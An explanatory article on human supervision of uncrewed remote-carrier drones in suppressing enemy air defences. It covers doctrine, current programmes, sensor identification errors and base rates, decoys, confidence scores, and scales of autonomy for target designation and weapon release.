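# Human supervision of uncrewed remote carriers in suppressing enemy air defences

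## What suppressing air defences means and what remote carriers do

Suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD) is the military task of keeping an enemy's ground-based radars and missiles from shooting down aircraft, either temporarily or permanently. Air forces have mostly used crewed aircraft for this task. Several now plan to send uncrewed aircraft, which European programmes call remote carriers, ahead of the pilots to find radars and launchers, jam them or attack them. Software is meant to do part of the searching and sorting. This raises the question of which decisions in an attack a person must still make, and what that person must know for the decision to count as control. Much of the debate uses the term "meaningful human control", the standard that human control over force must be substantive and not merely formal.

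### Suppression and destruction

NATO's current manual, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026), defines the purpose of suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD) as neutralising, destroying or temporarily degrading an enemy's surface-based air defences "by destructive and/or disruptive means". Suppression therefore includes destruction. A missile that wrecks a radar suppresses the battery that depends on it, and so does a jammer that blinds the same radar while a strike force flies past. The US Air Force calls the lethal part destruction of enemy air defences, or DEAD, according to JED (2024), a journal on electromagnetic warfare.

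An operator can switch off a jammer but cannot undo a missile strike, and this difference matters to the person who has to approve the action. In *An MDO Approach to NATO's Counter-IADS Strategy* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Athanasios Sdrakas of NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre describes the effects of cyber and electromagnetic means as time-limited and reversible. A mistaken identification does less harm when the effect wears off, although jamming can still disturb civilian users of the same frequencies.

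The drawback of suppression is that the defences can recover. Sdrakas writes that in the war of June 2025, Iran moved its missile systems and restored coverage within 24 to 48 hours of the first Israeli strikes, and Israel had to suppress the same defences repeatedly. That timing is uncertain, because the newspaper article he cites for the passage is dated 1 June, before the war began. The general pattern is still plausible, because most modern missile systems are mobile.

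The time available for decisions also varies with the type of suppression. The US Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) divides suppression into three categories. Theatre-wide suppression targets the assets whose loss would most weaken the enemy's whole system. Localised suppression covers the area around a particular target or flight route. Opportune suppression is usually unplanned, and involves a crew defending itself or attacking a target it happens to find. The commander normally sets rules of engagement for this purpose, which are orders that state when, where and against what a force may act. A staff can study a theatre-wide target for days, while a crew under fire may have seconds. The Air Force has since replaced the 2019 edition, and the current one, *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-01*, dates from June 2023.

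### The parts of an air defence system

A modern air defence is a network of vehicles and buildings, often spread over a large area, and military writers call it an integrated air defence system. Its main parts are these:

- Search radars watch a wide area and report what flies there.
- Fire-control radars follow a particular aircraft closely enough to guide a missile to it.
- Launchers hold the missiles, in mobile systems on lorries or tracked vehicles.
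- Command posts combine the reports of several radars and assign targets to launchers.
- Radio links and cables carry those reports and orders.
- Generators supply the power.
- Supply vehicles bring fuel, spare parts and fresh missiles.

A launcher fires the missiles, but it depends on everything else in the list. Its crew needs a radar picture to know where to aim, and it can't keep firing without resupply once it has used what it carries. Sdrakas therefore wants NATO to put pressure on the enemy's whole decision chain, including data links, software and command posts, instead of attacking individual radars.

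Doctrine does not always clearly separate suppression from other attacks. The US Air Force lists fuel, supplies and launchers as targets of "attack operations", a neighbouring category within the fight for control of the air, but concedes that a strike on a missile site could count as either attack operations or suppression. NATO likewise places command and supporting infrastructure under surface attack. The label changes little for the crew. It matters more that supporting equipment is harder to judge. A fire-control radar has few civilian lookalikes, and its transmissions help identify it. A fuel lorry or a generator may look exactly like one that serves a farm or a hospital, so a person who approves an attack on it needs evidence of what it is doing and for whom, not just an image of it.

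### What counts as a remote carrier

A remote carrier is an uncrewed aircraft that carries sensors, jammers or weapons and works with a crewed aircraft. The term comes from the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a programme of France, Germany and Spain, which planned a new fighter, a family of carriers to accompany it and a "combat cloud", a network that shares and combines data among aircraft, drones and command posts. The United States calls its own version a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), meaning an aircraft that flies and fights alongside fighters. The European term is broader because it also includes smaller craft that may not be recovered after a mission.

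A remote carrier's human partner gives it tasks, and software flies it. This differs from the kind of drone most people think of, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, which a crew on the ground flies over a satellite link. In an American test in October 2026, a fighter pilot gave a CCA broad instructions, which its onboard software turned into manoeuvres, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

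A cruise missile also flies itself, but it is a one-way weapon, normally sent to a target that people chose before launch. A loitering munition is also a one-way weapon, but it can circle over an area until it or its operator finds something to hit. The Israeli Harpy, which homes on radar emissions, is an old example used to suppress air defences. A decoy imitates a larger aircraft on enemy radar screens and does not need to carry a weapon.

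These categories overlap. A small carrier may be cheap enough to be expendable, and one with the right payload can act as a decoy. But carriers differ from loitering munitions in a way that affects human control. Once someone launches a loitering munition, the weapon is on its way and they can at best call it off. A carrier can search for an hour, report what it has found and return with its weapons still on board, so designers and commanders can choose to require another decision between launching the aircraft and releasing a weapon.

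Remote carriers need not be armed. Britain's Royal Air Force has had StormShroud, an uncrewed jammer, ready for deployment in a minimal form since April 2025 (European Security & Defence, *ripples in the air rupture in the ether*, 2025). It is a "stand-in" jammer, which works close to the enemy radar, where air forces would rather not send a crewed jamming aircraft.

### Why air forces want them in front

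The most obvious reason to use remote carriers is to reduce the risk to pilots. NATO acknowledges that no measure can eliminate the risk to crews, especially where the threat is high, and few places are more dangerous to an aircraft than the airspace over a working missile battery. A commander can accept losing a carrier more readily than losing a crew, and so can send the carrier closer and sooner.

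Going closer also gives the force a better view. Several carriers can observe the same site from different sides, and one can inspect a vehicle while another scans for radar signals. Ukraine has shown that cheap, simple drones are useful for this kind of work too. Sdrakas writes that Ukrainian forces used small military and commercial drones to identify Russian radars and missile systems, then passed the positions to artillery, rocket launchers and attack drones. The drone that found a target and the weapon that attacked it often belonged to different branches of the armed forces.

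European air forces in particular have few aircraft for this mission. According to Sdrakas, NATO depended almost entirely on American aircraft to suppress Libya's mostly antiquated defences in 2011. The gap would be worse against the dense defences that protect Russian forces. *Rebalancing European Joint Fires to Deter Russia*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that European air forces would currently struggle against them without large-scale American help. Uncrewed aircraft could put more sensors and weapons in the air without requiring a trained pilot for each one.

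NATO, however, still holds in its doctrine that most core air missions need a crew on board, especially in contested airspace where command and control may be weak. Commanders would most like to spare their pilots from the airspace around enemy missiles, but that is also where the enemy will try hardest to cut the link between a carrier and its supervisor. A force that takes people out of the aircraft therefore has to rely on that link or let the software decide more.

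### The state of the programmes

The European programme that gave remote carriers their name no longer includes a joint fighter. French President Emmanuel Macron and German Chancellor Angela Merkel launched the programme in 2017. Two years later the French manufacturer Dassault took the lead on the fighter and Airbus on the remote carriers and the combat cloud, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*. The companies then fell out over control and intellectual property. The governments also wanted different aircraft, because France needed one that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a ship, and Germany did not. Macron and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz gave up on the joint fighter in June 2026, according to two German officials cited in Rinke's (2026) *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*.

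The rest of FCAS may survive. Rinke wrote that officials were looking for a way to keep the FCAS name for the systems outside the fighter, and in July Macron confirmed that cooperation on other elements would continue. Both accounts mention the combat cloud but neither singles out the remote carriers, so their future as a joint project can reasonably be inferred but has not been announced.

Germany has not yet chosen the fighter its remote carriers would accompany. Defence Minister Boris Pistorius expects a decision by the end of March 2027, according to dpa's *Germany's Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026). He named two options: joining the Global Combat Air Programme of Britain, Italy and Japan, or an Airbus-led project with other European partners that would deliver in the early 2040s. Linnemann's *Schweden oder Briten* (2026) reported in October that a German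 defence ministry paper is said to favour Sweden and Spain over Britain.

The American programme is further along. The Air Force awarded its first production contracts for collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) to General Atomics and Anduril in June 2026, and in September Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced a goal of 500 aircraft by 2032 (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026). That is more than the service had recently planned (Trevithick, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, 2026). Airforce Technology describes the 500 as combat-ready and semi-autonomous, and as part of an eventual fleet of 1,000. For fiscal year 2027, the Air Force has requested about $1 billion to buy CCAs and $1.37 billion for research and development.

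These are intentions, and the service has only begun to work out how to maintain such a fleet. In October, Lieutenant General Linda Hurry, who heads Air Force Materiel Command, said of that work, "Honestly, we're just starting" (The Vanguard USA, *Air Force just starting CCA drone sustainment planning*).

The flight tests also provide little evidence about SEAD. On 26 October several CCAs flew in formation for the first time, using Shield AI software, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. They practised tactics against other aircraft, which requires different skills from finding and judging a camouflaged vehicle on the ground. Shield AI did not disclose how many CCAs took part or of which type.

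### A mission from take-off to damage assessment

NATO describes the use of air power against enemy forces as a sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A hypothetical mission shows where people could take part in this sequence.

A group of strike aircraft has to cross a stretch of coast at a set hour, and intelligence officers believe a mobile missile battery guards it. The evening before, planners mark the area where the carriers may search, list the places nobody may attack and settle the rules of engagement. They make these decisions, which will shape the attack, without having seen the target.

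Four carriers take off, and a two-seat fighter follows well behind them. The fighter carries the mission commander, who directs the carriers and is responsible for the mission, and a payload operator, who directs their sensors and reviews what they detect. Near the coast, one carrier picks up a radar signal. Its software estimates the radar's position and proposes sending a second carrier to look. The payload operator could approve the detour or let the software decide. A mistake would waste fuel and perhaps lose a carrier.

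The second carrier's camera shows five vehicles at the edge of a wood. A recognition algorithm labels one as a radar and two as launchers. It gives each label a confidence score, which measures how well the image fits the category, not how likely the vehicle is to be hostile. It does not label the two lorries beside them. The payload operator compares the images with the radar signal and with what intelligence officers knew the day before. She concludes that the radar and launchers belong to the enemy battery but is unsure about the lorries. The mission commander designates the radar and launchers as targets, but not the lorries.

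He then has to choose between jamming the radar and striking it with a missile. Jamming it for a quarter of an hour would get the strike group across. A missile would also protect the return flight, but would probably kill the soldiers in the vehicle and anyone near the lorries. He chooses the missile and authorises that one attack. Depending on the weapon and the link, he may still be able to call it off after release.

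The same aircraft could fly the mission with far fewer human decisions. Suppose the commander had approved, before take-off, an attack on any radar of this type inside the search area, and software had done everything from identification to weapon release. The carrier would then have been an autonomous weapon system, one that selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The commander would still have made a decision, but before anybody knew about the lorries.

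After the strike the radar is silent, and smoke covers the site. The missile may have destroyed the radar, or the crew may have switched it off. A third carrier passes overhead to photograph the site for the damage assessment, and the payload operator sees that the radar's antenna is still upright and the two lorries have gone. The commander now has to decide whether to attack again or hold back the strike group.

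## How carriers' sensors find and identify air defence equipment

In the hypothetical mission, the software classified the vehicles by type from an image, but the payload operator needed other evidence to conclude that the vehicles were the enemy's. Much confusion about automated targeting comes from treating these two steps as one.

### Detection, recognition, identification and designation

NATO's glossary *AAP-06(2017)*, since replaced by a newer edition, defines detection as the discovery of a person, object or phenomenon "of potential military significance". A warm patch under trees or an unexplained radar transmission can count.

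Recognition assigns an object to a type, such as a lorry, a tracked launcher or a particular model of radar. Identification adds the judgement that the object belongs to the enemy. A picture can be enough to recognise an object but not to identify it. Both armies in the war in Ukraine have used the Soviet-designed Buk missile system, so software could correctly recognise a Buk launcher without the operator knowing whose it was. She would need other evidence, such as where the vehicle came from or where friendly units report their own launchers to be.

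Designation is the decision to mark an identified object for attack, which a sensor cannot make. A commander may leave a correctly identified radar alone because it stands next to a clinic, or because the strike group has changed its route. Authorisation is a further step, in which someone decides that the attack may go ahead.

Engineers sometimes use these words differently. In work on imaging sensors, "identification" often means naming the exact model, so a manufacturer can accurately advertise automatic identification for a system that cannot tell friend from enemy. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds pictures from radar echoes. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software for SAR, divides the task into detection and classification, and its example of a classified target is an oil tanker.

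Some tests don't even require software to distinguish between types of vehicle. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) measured how well available software found people and vehicles in a military setting. It put cars, buses, military trucks and tanks into a single "vehicle" class because some of the software had been trained on civilian images. Software could therefore get a perfect score without being able to tell a bus from a tank.

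Software also doesn't have to name an exact type of equipment. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, arranges the possible identifications in a tree, from broad categories such as land or air down to specific models, and adds a method for choosing which level to report. A reliable report of "tracked vehicle" is more useful to an operator than a guess at the model. Farrell notes that the certainty an operator needs before anyone decides on an attack depends on the rules of engagement.

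### What a camera and a signals receiver contribute

An optical camera records shapes and surroundings. A person can use the picture to check the software's label, count the vehicles, see whether an antenna is up, and notice a farmhouse or people on foot. Cloud, smoke, foliage and camouflage make the picture worse. A camera that shows enough detail to recognise a vehicle covers only a small area at a time.

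A signals receiver detects radar and radio transmissions without transmitting anything. Manufacturers usually call such equipment electronic support measures, or ESM. Different types of radar transmit in different patterns, so software can compare a signal with a library of known ones and suggest a type. The receiver covers a wide area and works through cloud. It measures the direction a signal comes from, and directions measured from several places cross at an estimated position. However, this estimate covers an area that may contain several vehicles. A receiver also can't find a radar that its crew has switched off.

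Sensor fusion combines reports from different sensors into one estimate. Its simplest benefit is that the operator can use the receiver's reports to decide where to point the camera. The two sensors can also confirm each other's reports, because they tend to fail for different reasons. Fog that hides a launcher from the camera does not stop the receiver from detecting radar signals, and a lorry that looks like a radar vehicle does not normally transmit like one.

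According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Matrix Research to use artificial intelligence (AI) for combat identification* (2026), the US Air Force Research Laboratory gave Matrix Research a $15 million contract to develop combat identification software in a project called CATCH. The software is meant to combine data from radar, infrared and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and to support human decisions in attacks on air and ground targets. The contract shows what the Air Force wants the software to do, but there are no results yet to show how well it works.

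Fusion can attach good evidence to the wrong object. Farrell describes two tracks, each a record of one object's positions over time. Earlier evidence shows that one object is an adversary and the other a civilian, but their paths cross, and afterwards the sensor data no longer shows which is which. Farrell wants the software to give both tracks the same uncertain identification until new evidence arrives. If an image then shows that one of them is the civilian, the other must be the adversary, provided that no third vehicle has joined them. A person who doesn't know that the paths crossed could approve an attack on the civilian based on evidence that was correct when the sensor collected it.

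### The 2022 demonstration in Finland

The best-known European trial of this division of labour took place over Rovajärvi in northern Finland in late summer 2022. Airbus led the trial and announced it that December as Europe's first large-scale "multi-domain" flight demonstration, meaning one that combined aircraft and ground troops (Airbus, 2022). The German procurement office paid for it. In the scenario, special forces had to capture a fictional warlord, whose air defences had to be removed first.

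The company counted two fighters, one helicopter and five remote carriers in the mission. One fighter was a Learjet 35, a business jet standing in for a combat aircraft, whose crew commanded the carriers. The other fighter was simulated. The carriers were modified Do-DT25 drones. Two detected the warlord's missile positions with signals receivers from the missile company MBDA Germany. The other three had cameras, which recorded the positions and confirmed them visually.

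Airbus says the carriers detected and marked the missile sites, and the fighter crews then destroyed them. The attack was presumably simulated, since one fighter was simulated, the other was a business jet, and Airbus mentions no weapon. Control of the carriers also shifted during the flight. The helicopter's crew commanded one of the camera drones from the cockpit, and a controller with the ground troops partly took over a camera drone to assess the result.

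The demonstration is evidence that a crew in the air can direct several carriers, that aircraft and troops can exchange data over a shared network, and that receivers and cameras on separate aircraft can work on the same target. It does not show how often the carriers would misidentify a target. *Future Combat Air System*, a slide presentation by Fichefeux, the head of the company's FCAS programme, lists "AI-based automatic target identification" among the capabilities demonstrated, but gives no figures for how many vehicles the software examined or misidentified. Aviation Today reported the company's account without independently assessing it.

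Airbus's project manager, Thomas Gottmann, said that the scenario had gone according to plan, as a demonstration for customers should. A test of identification needs unexpected conditions, such as civilian traffic near the site, decoys, and a vehicle new to the software, and Airbus reports none of these. Gottmann also expects real missions to need "high levels of autonomy with only little direct and indirect human control". If he is right, the missing error rates are the most important thing to find out.

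### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good algorithm can produce mostly false alarms when the objects it is meant to detect are rare. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real system.

Suppose there are 200 vehicles in the search area and 4 of them are air defence vehicles. An algorithm examines the images and flags 90% of the air defence vehicles and 5% of the other 196. On average, it flags 3.6 air defence vehicles and 9.8 others, so only 27% of its flags are correct. The algorithm rarely flags an ordinary vehicle, but there are so many of them that its false flags outnumber its correct ones.

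When a signals receiver is added, it detects a matching radar signal for 80% of the correct flags and 4% of the false ones.

| | Air defence vehicles | Other vehicles | Share that are air defence vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the search area | 4 | 196 | 2% |
| Flagged from the image | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27% |
| Flagged, with a matching signal | 2.88 | 0.39 | 88% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. At the start the odds that a vehicle picked at random is an air defence vehicle are 4 to 196, or 1 to 49. The algorithm is 18 times as likely to flag an air defence vehicle as any other (0.90 ÷ 0.05). The signal is 20 times as likely to accompany a correct flag as a false one (0.80 ÷ 0.04). Multiplying gives

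(1 ÷ 49) × 18 × 20 ≈ 7.3,

or odds of about 7.3 to 1, which is 88%.

The factors 18 and 20 depend on the sensors, while the odds of 1 to 49 depend on the place. Statisticians call the share of vehicles there that are air defence vehicles, here 2%, the base rate. If the aircraft moves to a busier area with 2,000 vehicles, of which 4 are again air defence vehicles, a vehicle flagged by both sensors is an air defence vehicle only 42% of the time. To judge how far to trust a flag, a commander therefore needs some idea of what else is on the roads as well as the supplier's accuracy figure.

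If confirmation required detection by both sensors, the carriers would on average confirm only 2.88 of the 4 air defence vehicles. Most of the others would be vehicles that the algorithm had flagged but the receiver had not detected, perhaps because the radar was off. A strike group that took the missing signal as proof of safety could fly over a working battery.

### Decoys and errors that sensors share

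The rise from 27% to 88% depends on the signal being rare among vehicles the camera flags wrongly. Designers might measure the 4% in a trial on ordinary lorries and then apply it to whatever the camera flags. This assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, meaning that, given what a vehicle really is, a mistake by one sensor does not make a mistake by the other more likely. That assumption is doubtful near a missile battery.

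Vehicles parked beside a radar may be wrongly credited with its signal, because the receiver locates only a patch of ground and software may attribute the signal to every vehicle in it. If half of the 9.8 false flags were close enough to a real radar to be credited with its signal, 4.9 false flags would carry the cue alongside the 2.88 correct ones. The share of flags with the cue that were correct would fall from 88% to 37%, even with both sensors working normally.

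Decoys are designed to break the assumption. Suppose the defenders add four dummies that look like the real vehicles and imitate their transmissions well enough to produce the same flags and signals. About 2.88 dummies would then pass both checks, the same number as real vehicles, and only 47% of the confirmed flags would be right. A second sensor helps against a decoy only if it measures something the decoy does not imitate.

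NATO pilots were misled by decoys and also misidentified real vehicles during the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. Yugoslav forces put out dummy tanks, guns and missile launchers, and allied pilots, who flew high for much of the campaign to avoid air defences, bombed some of the dummies. A year later, NATO and its critics still disagreed about how much real equipment the alliance had destroyed. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft attacked vehicles near Djakovica that the pilots took for a military convoy. The vehicles were carrying Kosovo Albanian refugees, and about 70 civilians died. People made these mistakes without recognition software, so having a person check the image does not guarantee correct identification either.

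The rule that combines the evidence can make matters worse. Farrell illustrates this with an old puzzle about two doctors. The first thinks a patient's headaches are 99% likely to come from a migraine and 1% likely to come from a stroke. The second puts allergies at 99% and a stroke at 1%. According to Farrell, two widely used methods, Bayesian inference and Dempster–Shafer combination, conclude that the patient has certainly had a stroke, because it is the only explanation both doctors consider possible. Its combined weight is only 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, but the methods discard everything the doctors disagree on and rescale what is left to 100%.

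Farrell prefers the transferable belief model, which does not rescale. It assigns 0.01% to stroke and 99.99% to the possibility that the true explanation is missing from the list. If a carrier's list of possible answers contains only real equipment, a fusion program that rescales will never identify a decoy, however badly the sensor readings conflict. The 99.99% calls for caution too, because a faulty sensor or evidence attached to the wrong vehicle can produce the same conflict. Whatever the cause, the operator needs to see that her sensor readings conflict, which a single combined score would hide.

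### What a confidence score measures

A confidence score such as "launcher, 98%" does not mean a 98% chance that the vehicle is an enemy launcher, and the way software calculates the number shows why. For each type it knows, a typical network calculates a raw value, which is higher the better the image fits. A formula called softmax turns the raw values z into shares that add up to 100%:

score of type i = exp(zᵢ) ÷ the sum of exp(z) over all known types.

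The scores depend only on the differences between the raw values. *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026) gives an example with four types. Raw values of 0, 5, 0 and 0 give the second type a score of about 98% (the paper prints 88%, apparently a slip). Raw values of −5, 0, −5 and −5 give the same score, although the image fits the second type much less well. The score is high only because the other three types fit even worse. A network trained on four types of military vehicle will still divide 100% among those four when it is given an image of a combine harvester.

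Developers can test a score against known answers and adjust it until labels with a score of 98% are right 98% of the time. The adjusted score is accurate only for a mix of vehicles like the one in the test. If launchers were as common as lorries in the test, the score for a launcher label will be far too high on a road where launchers are rare, as the worked example showed. The label also identifies only the type of vehicle, so the score doesn't cover whose vehicle it is. Any rule that permits an attack above a certain score has all of these limits.

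A low score can still be a useful warning. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a German sensor maker and a research institute, describes how a classifier scored a photograph of a whaling ship. The classifier gave 28% to "training ship", which the paper counts as rather civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat", which is military. A heat map of the parts of the image that influenced each score showed that the harpoon raised the military one. In the paper's scenario, a submarine officer zooms in, recognises the harpoon and concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat. Because the company and the institute chose this image to illustrate their point, it shows that a classifier can give low scores to an unfamiliar object, but not how often it does so.

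*Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes how recognition models often give unjustifiably high confidence to unknown objects that resemble a known type. A good decoy is such an object, so a model may confidently identify it as real air defence equipment.

*An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from civilian traffic, using a system that gives no label when its confidence is too low. On 311 images from a different collection, the share of minivans it declined to label rose from 2.4% to 25.0%. Its overall performance on minivans fell, but almost entirely because it abstained more often, with few additional wrong labels. A confidence threshold can therefore work on new data. However, minivans are not disguised, whereas air defence equipment may be. Each abstention also gives an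 operator another image to review, when they may already have too many.

### Unfamiliar vehicles and unfamiliar ground

Recognition accuracy can vary widely from one video to another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested a general-purpose model on 289 vehicle images from three publicly available wartime videos from Ukraine. The model sorted the vehicles into groups such as armoured personnel carriers and self-propelled artillery. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The researchers link these differences to video quality.

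These figures don't show the best a model could do, because nobody had trained this one for the task and the team was studying how to analyse errors. They may also overstate the model's performance, since its training data could have included the same footage. The spread is more informative than the average, because an operator who knows only the average can't tell whether her footage is more like the first video or the second.

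Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, found that much of the information needed to score well on a standard radar image test lies in the ground around the vehicle. The test uses MSTAR, a public collection covering ten military vehicles, one of them an anti-aircraft gun. Researchers have tested their software on it for more than 25 years, and current networks score about 99%. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and trained a network on what was left. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

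That shortcut fails when the ground changes. Shaya trained a network on images from two simple landscapes in a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types. Its accuracy was 96.8% on further images from the same landscapes, but 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Training and testing it on the vehicle alone, with the surroundings removed, raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did worse there than the ordinary network, at 16.8%. The paper is a preprint by a single author, but published results for other networks on the same test range from 12.9% to 33.6%, so the low accuracy is not due to one badly trained network. A carrier over enemy territory will usually observe ground that its developers could not image in advance.

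Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those in the training data. With the amount of training data held constant, it averaged 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Shaya then imitated a real reference library, in which most vehicles have images from the relevant angle and a few do not. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognised only 9.0% of the images of vehicles that lacked images from that angle in the library, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had them. It misidentified 89.5% of those images as vehicles that the library did cover from that angle.

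An air force is likely to have many images of its own vehicles and of common lorries, but few of an enemy's newest launcher. The result suggests that software would tend to label the new launcher as something familiar. It could also label an unusual civilian vehicle as a launcher. Shaya describes such errors as confident misidentifications, which goes slightly beyond the published results. They show which label the network assigned but not the scores, and the network had no "unknown" label.

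Shaya's proposed safeguard does not require a better network. The angle from which the aircraft took the image is known, so software can compare it with that of the nearest reference image for each candidate type and send the image to an analyst when the difference is too large. This check would detect a gap in the reference library, but not unfamiliar ground or a decoy seen from a familiar angle.

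## Which functions are automated and where a human can intervene

When a carrier's software sends a doubtful image to an analyst, the aircraft keeps flying itself while the analyst examines the image. How autonomous the aircraft is therefore depends on the task.

### Why a single level for the whole aircraft misleads

Engineers often rate a whole vehicle's automation on one scale. The best-known, from the Society of Automotive Engineers, runs from no automation to a car that never needs a driver. A single scale works tolerably well for cars because driving is one job, but a carrier mission involves at least seven jobs with little in common: flying, routing, sensor control (where the camera points and which signals the receiver monitors), recognition, designation, weapon release and damage assessment.

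An overall autonomy rating might put two armed drones in the middle of the scale even though one is far more worrying than the other. A pilot on the ground steers the more worrying drone by hand, but it fires a missile by itself at anything its software labels a launcher. The other drone flies and navigates without help, but fires only after a person has approved the target.

American carriers use separate software for flight and mission functions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026) distinguishes flight autonomy, which handles take-off, landing and following a set path, from mission autonomy, which turns a pilot's basic directions into complex actions. Collins Aerospace writes mission software for the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI for Anduril's. Both products must meet a common government standard so the Air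 Force can replace the software without replacing the aircraft.

The division of labour may also change quickly. According to UA.News, Shield AI expects the Air Force will eventually be able to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. The level of autonomy assigned to an aircraft type could then be out of date within a day.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, urged the department to stop debating levels of autonomy. The board objected that such levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its supervisor work together.

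Some functions that seem harmless can still cause harm. Sensor control is one example, because the payload operator sees only what the camera records. If software had zoomed in on the radar in the hypothetical mission, she might never have seen the two lorries beside it. Damage assessment is another, because a commander who wrongly believes that the radar still works may fire a second missile.

### In, on and out of the loop

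Military writers describe a person as in, on or out of "the loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. The easiest way to tell the three apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

When the operator is in the loop, the software attacks only if she approves. When she is on the loop, it attacks unless she stops it. When she is out of the loop, it attacks and she cannot stop it.

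*The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, a white paper on the European programme by Airbus engineers Azzano, Boria and colleagues, defines the terms in much the same way. Its definition of "in the loop" is slightly stricter, because the human both decides and acts. Read literally, it would exclude a commander who approves an attack that software then carries out. The looser reading, in which approval is enough, is more common and fits remote carriers better, since nobody is on board to fire a weapon.

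Whether a person is in the loop depends on circumstances as well as design. An operator may have a button that stops an attack, but if the radio link has failed or she has half a second to react, she is out of the loop for that attack, regardless of her official role. When the link fails, a carrier that requires her approval will hold its fire, while one designed to attack unless she vetoes it will attack.

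An aircraft that waited for permission to avoid a collision could crash, so designers normally let it manoeuvre unless the operator objects. A missile launch can instead require the operator's approval. Jamming is harder to classify, but because its effect is temporary, a veto may be enough where no civilians use the same frequencies. The same carrier can sensibly have a person in the loop for launching missiles and on the loop for flying.

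### A ten-step scale applied to one mission

These terms are still coarse. A commander who chooses among all the vehicles in a scene and one who answers yes or no to a single suggestion are both in the loop. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a finer scale in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). In slightly simplified wording, the computer:

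1. offers no help
2. offers a complete set of options
3. narrows the options down to a few
4. suggests one option
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves
6. gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out
7. acts, then informs the person
8. acts, and informs the person only if asked
9. acts, and informs the person only if it decides to
10. decides everything and ignores the person

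The boundary between having a human in the loop and on the loop lies between steps 5 and 6. From step 7 upwards, the person learns of an action only afterwards, if at all. That may be acceptable in a continuous task such as flying, where she can still correct what happens next, but learning of a missile launch afterwards doesn't help her if she can't call the missile off.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree. The ten steps mainly describe the choice of an action. They were more willing to accept high automation in gathering and analysing information than in choices where an error could have serious consequences.

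The table applies the scale to both versions of the hypothetical mission. In the first, the commander approves an attack on one radar. In the second, he gives approval before take-off to attack any radar of that type. The numbers are illustrative.

| Function | One radar approved | Whole type approved in advance | If nobody responds in the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying | 8 | 8 | The carrier flies on |
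| Routing | 5 | 7 | The second carrier makes no detour |
| Sensor control | 7 | 7 | The camera still turns towards the signal |
| Recognition | 4 | 7 | The label remains a suggestion |
| Designation | 1 | 7 | The carrier has no target |
| Weapon release | 5 | 7 | The missile stays on board |
| Damage assessment | 1 | 1 | The result remains unknown |

Flying is equally automated in both versions. They differ most in target designation. An observer watching both aircraft on radar might see no difference until the missile launched.

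Some of these ratings are debatable. Designation gets a 1 in the first version because the commander marks the targets himself. But the software has already labelled three of the five vehicles, and people tend to look at labelled ones first. This in effect narrows his options, which is step 3 on the scale.

A defender of the second version could also claim a 5 for weapon release, since a person gave approval and a machine acted on it. This can't be settled using the scale, which records whether a person approves but not how much the approval covers. In the first version the approval covers one vehicle that the commander has seen, while in the second it covers every radar of a certain type, over a whole area and for as long as the search lasts. A level therefore means little unless its user also states what the person approved.

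### What the F-22 test disclosed

The American flight test of October 2026 shows how hard it is to place a real aircraft on such a scale. The pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a single YFQ-44A, Anduril's CCA. Cristina Stassis reported in Military Times that the pilot gave high-level directives, which the onboard software interpreted and executed in real time. ExecutiveGov says the pilot sent the aircraft orders "rather than flying it directly". The software therefore flew the aircraft and worked out at least some of the manoeuvres.

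The combat was simulated. The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres the aircraft flew, which combat tasks it simulated, or details of the autonomy software, according to Airforce Technology. Shield AI later claimed, in November, that its Hivemind autonomy software had executed directives from an airborne F-22 pilot (Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*), presumably on the same flight.

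The most important missing detail is what orders the pilot gave. "Patrol this area", "attack that radar" and "attack any radar you find" are all high-level orders that leave the flying to the machine, but only the third also leaves it to designate the target.

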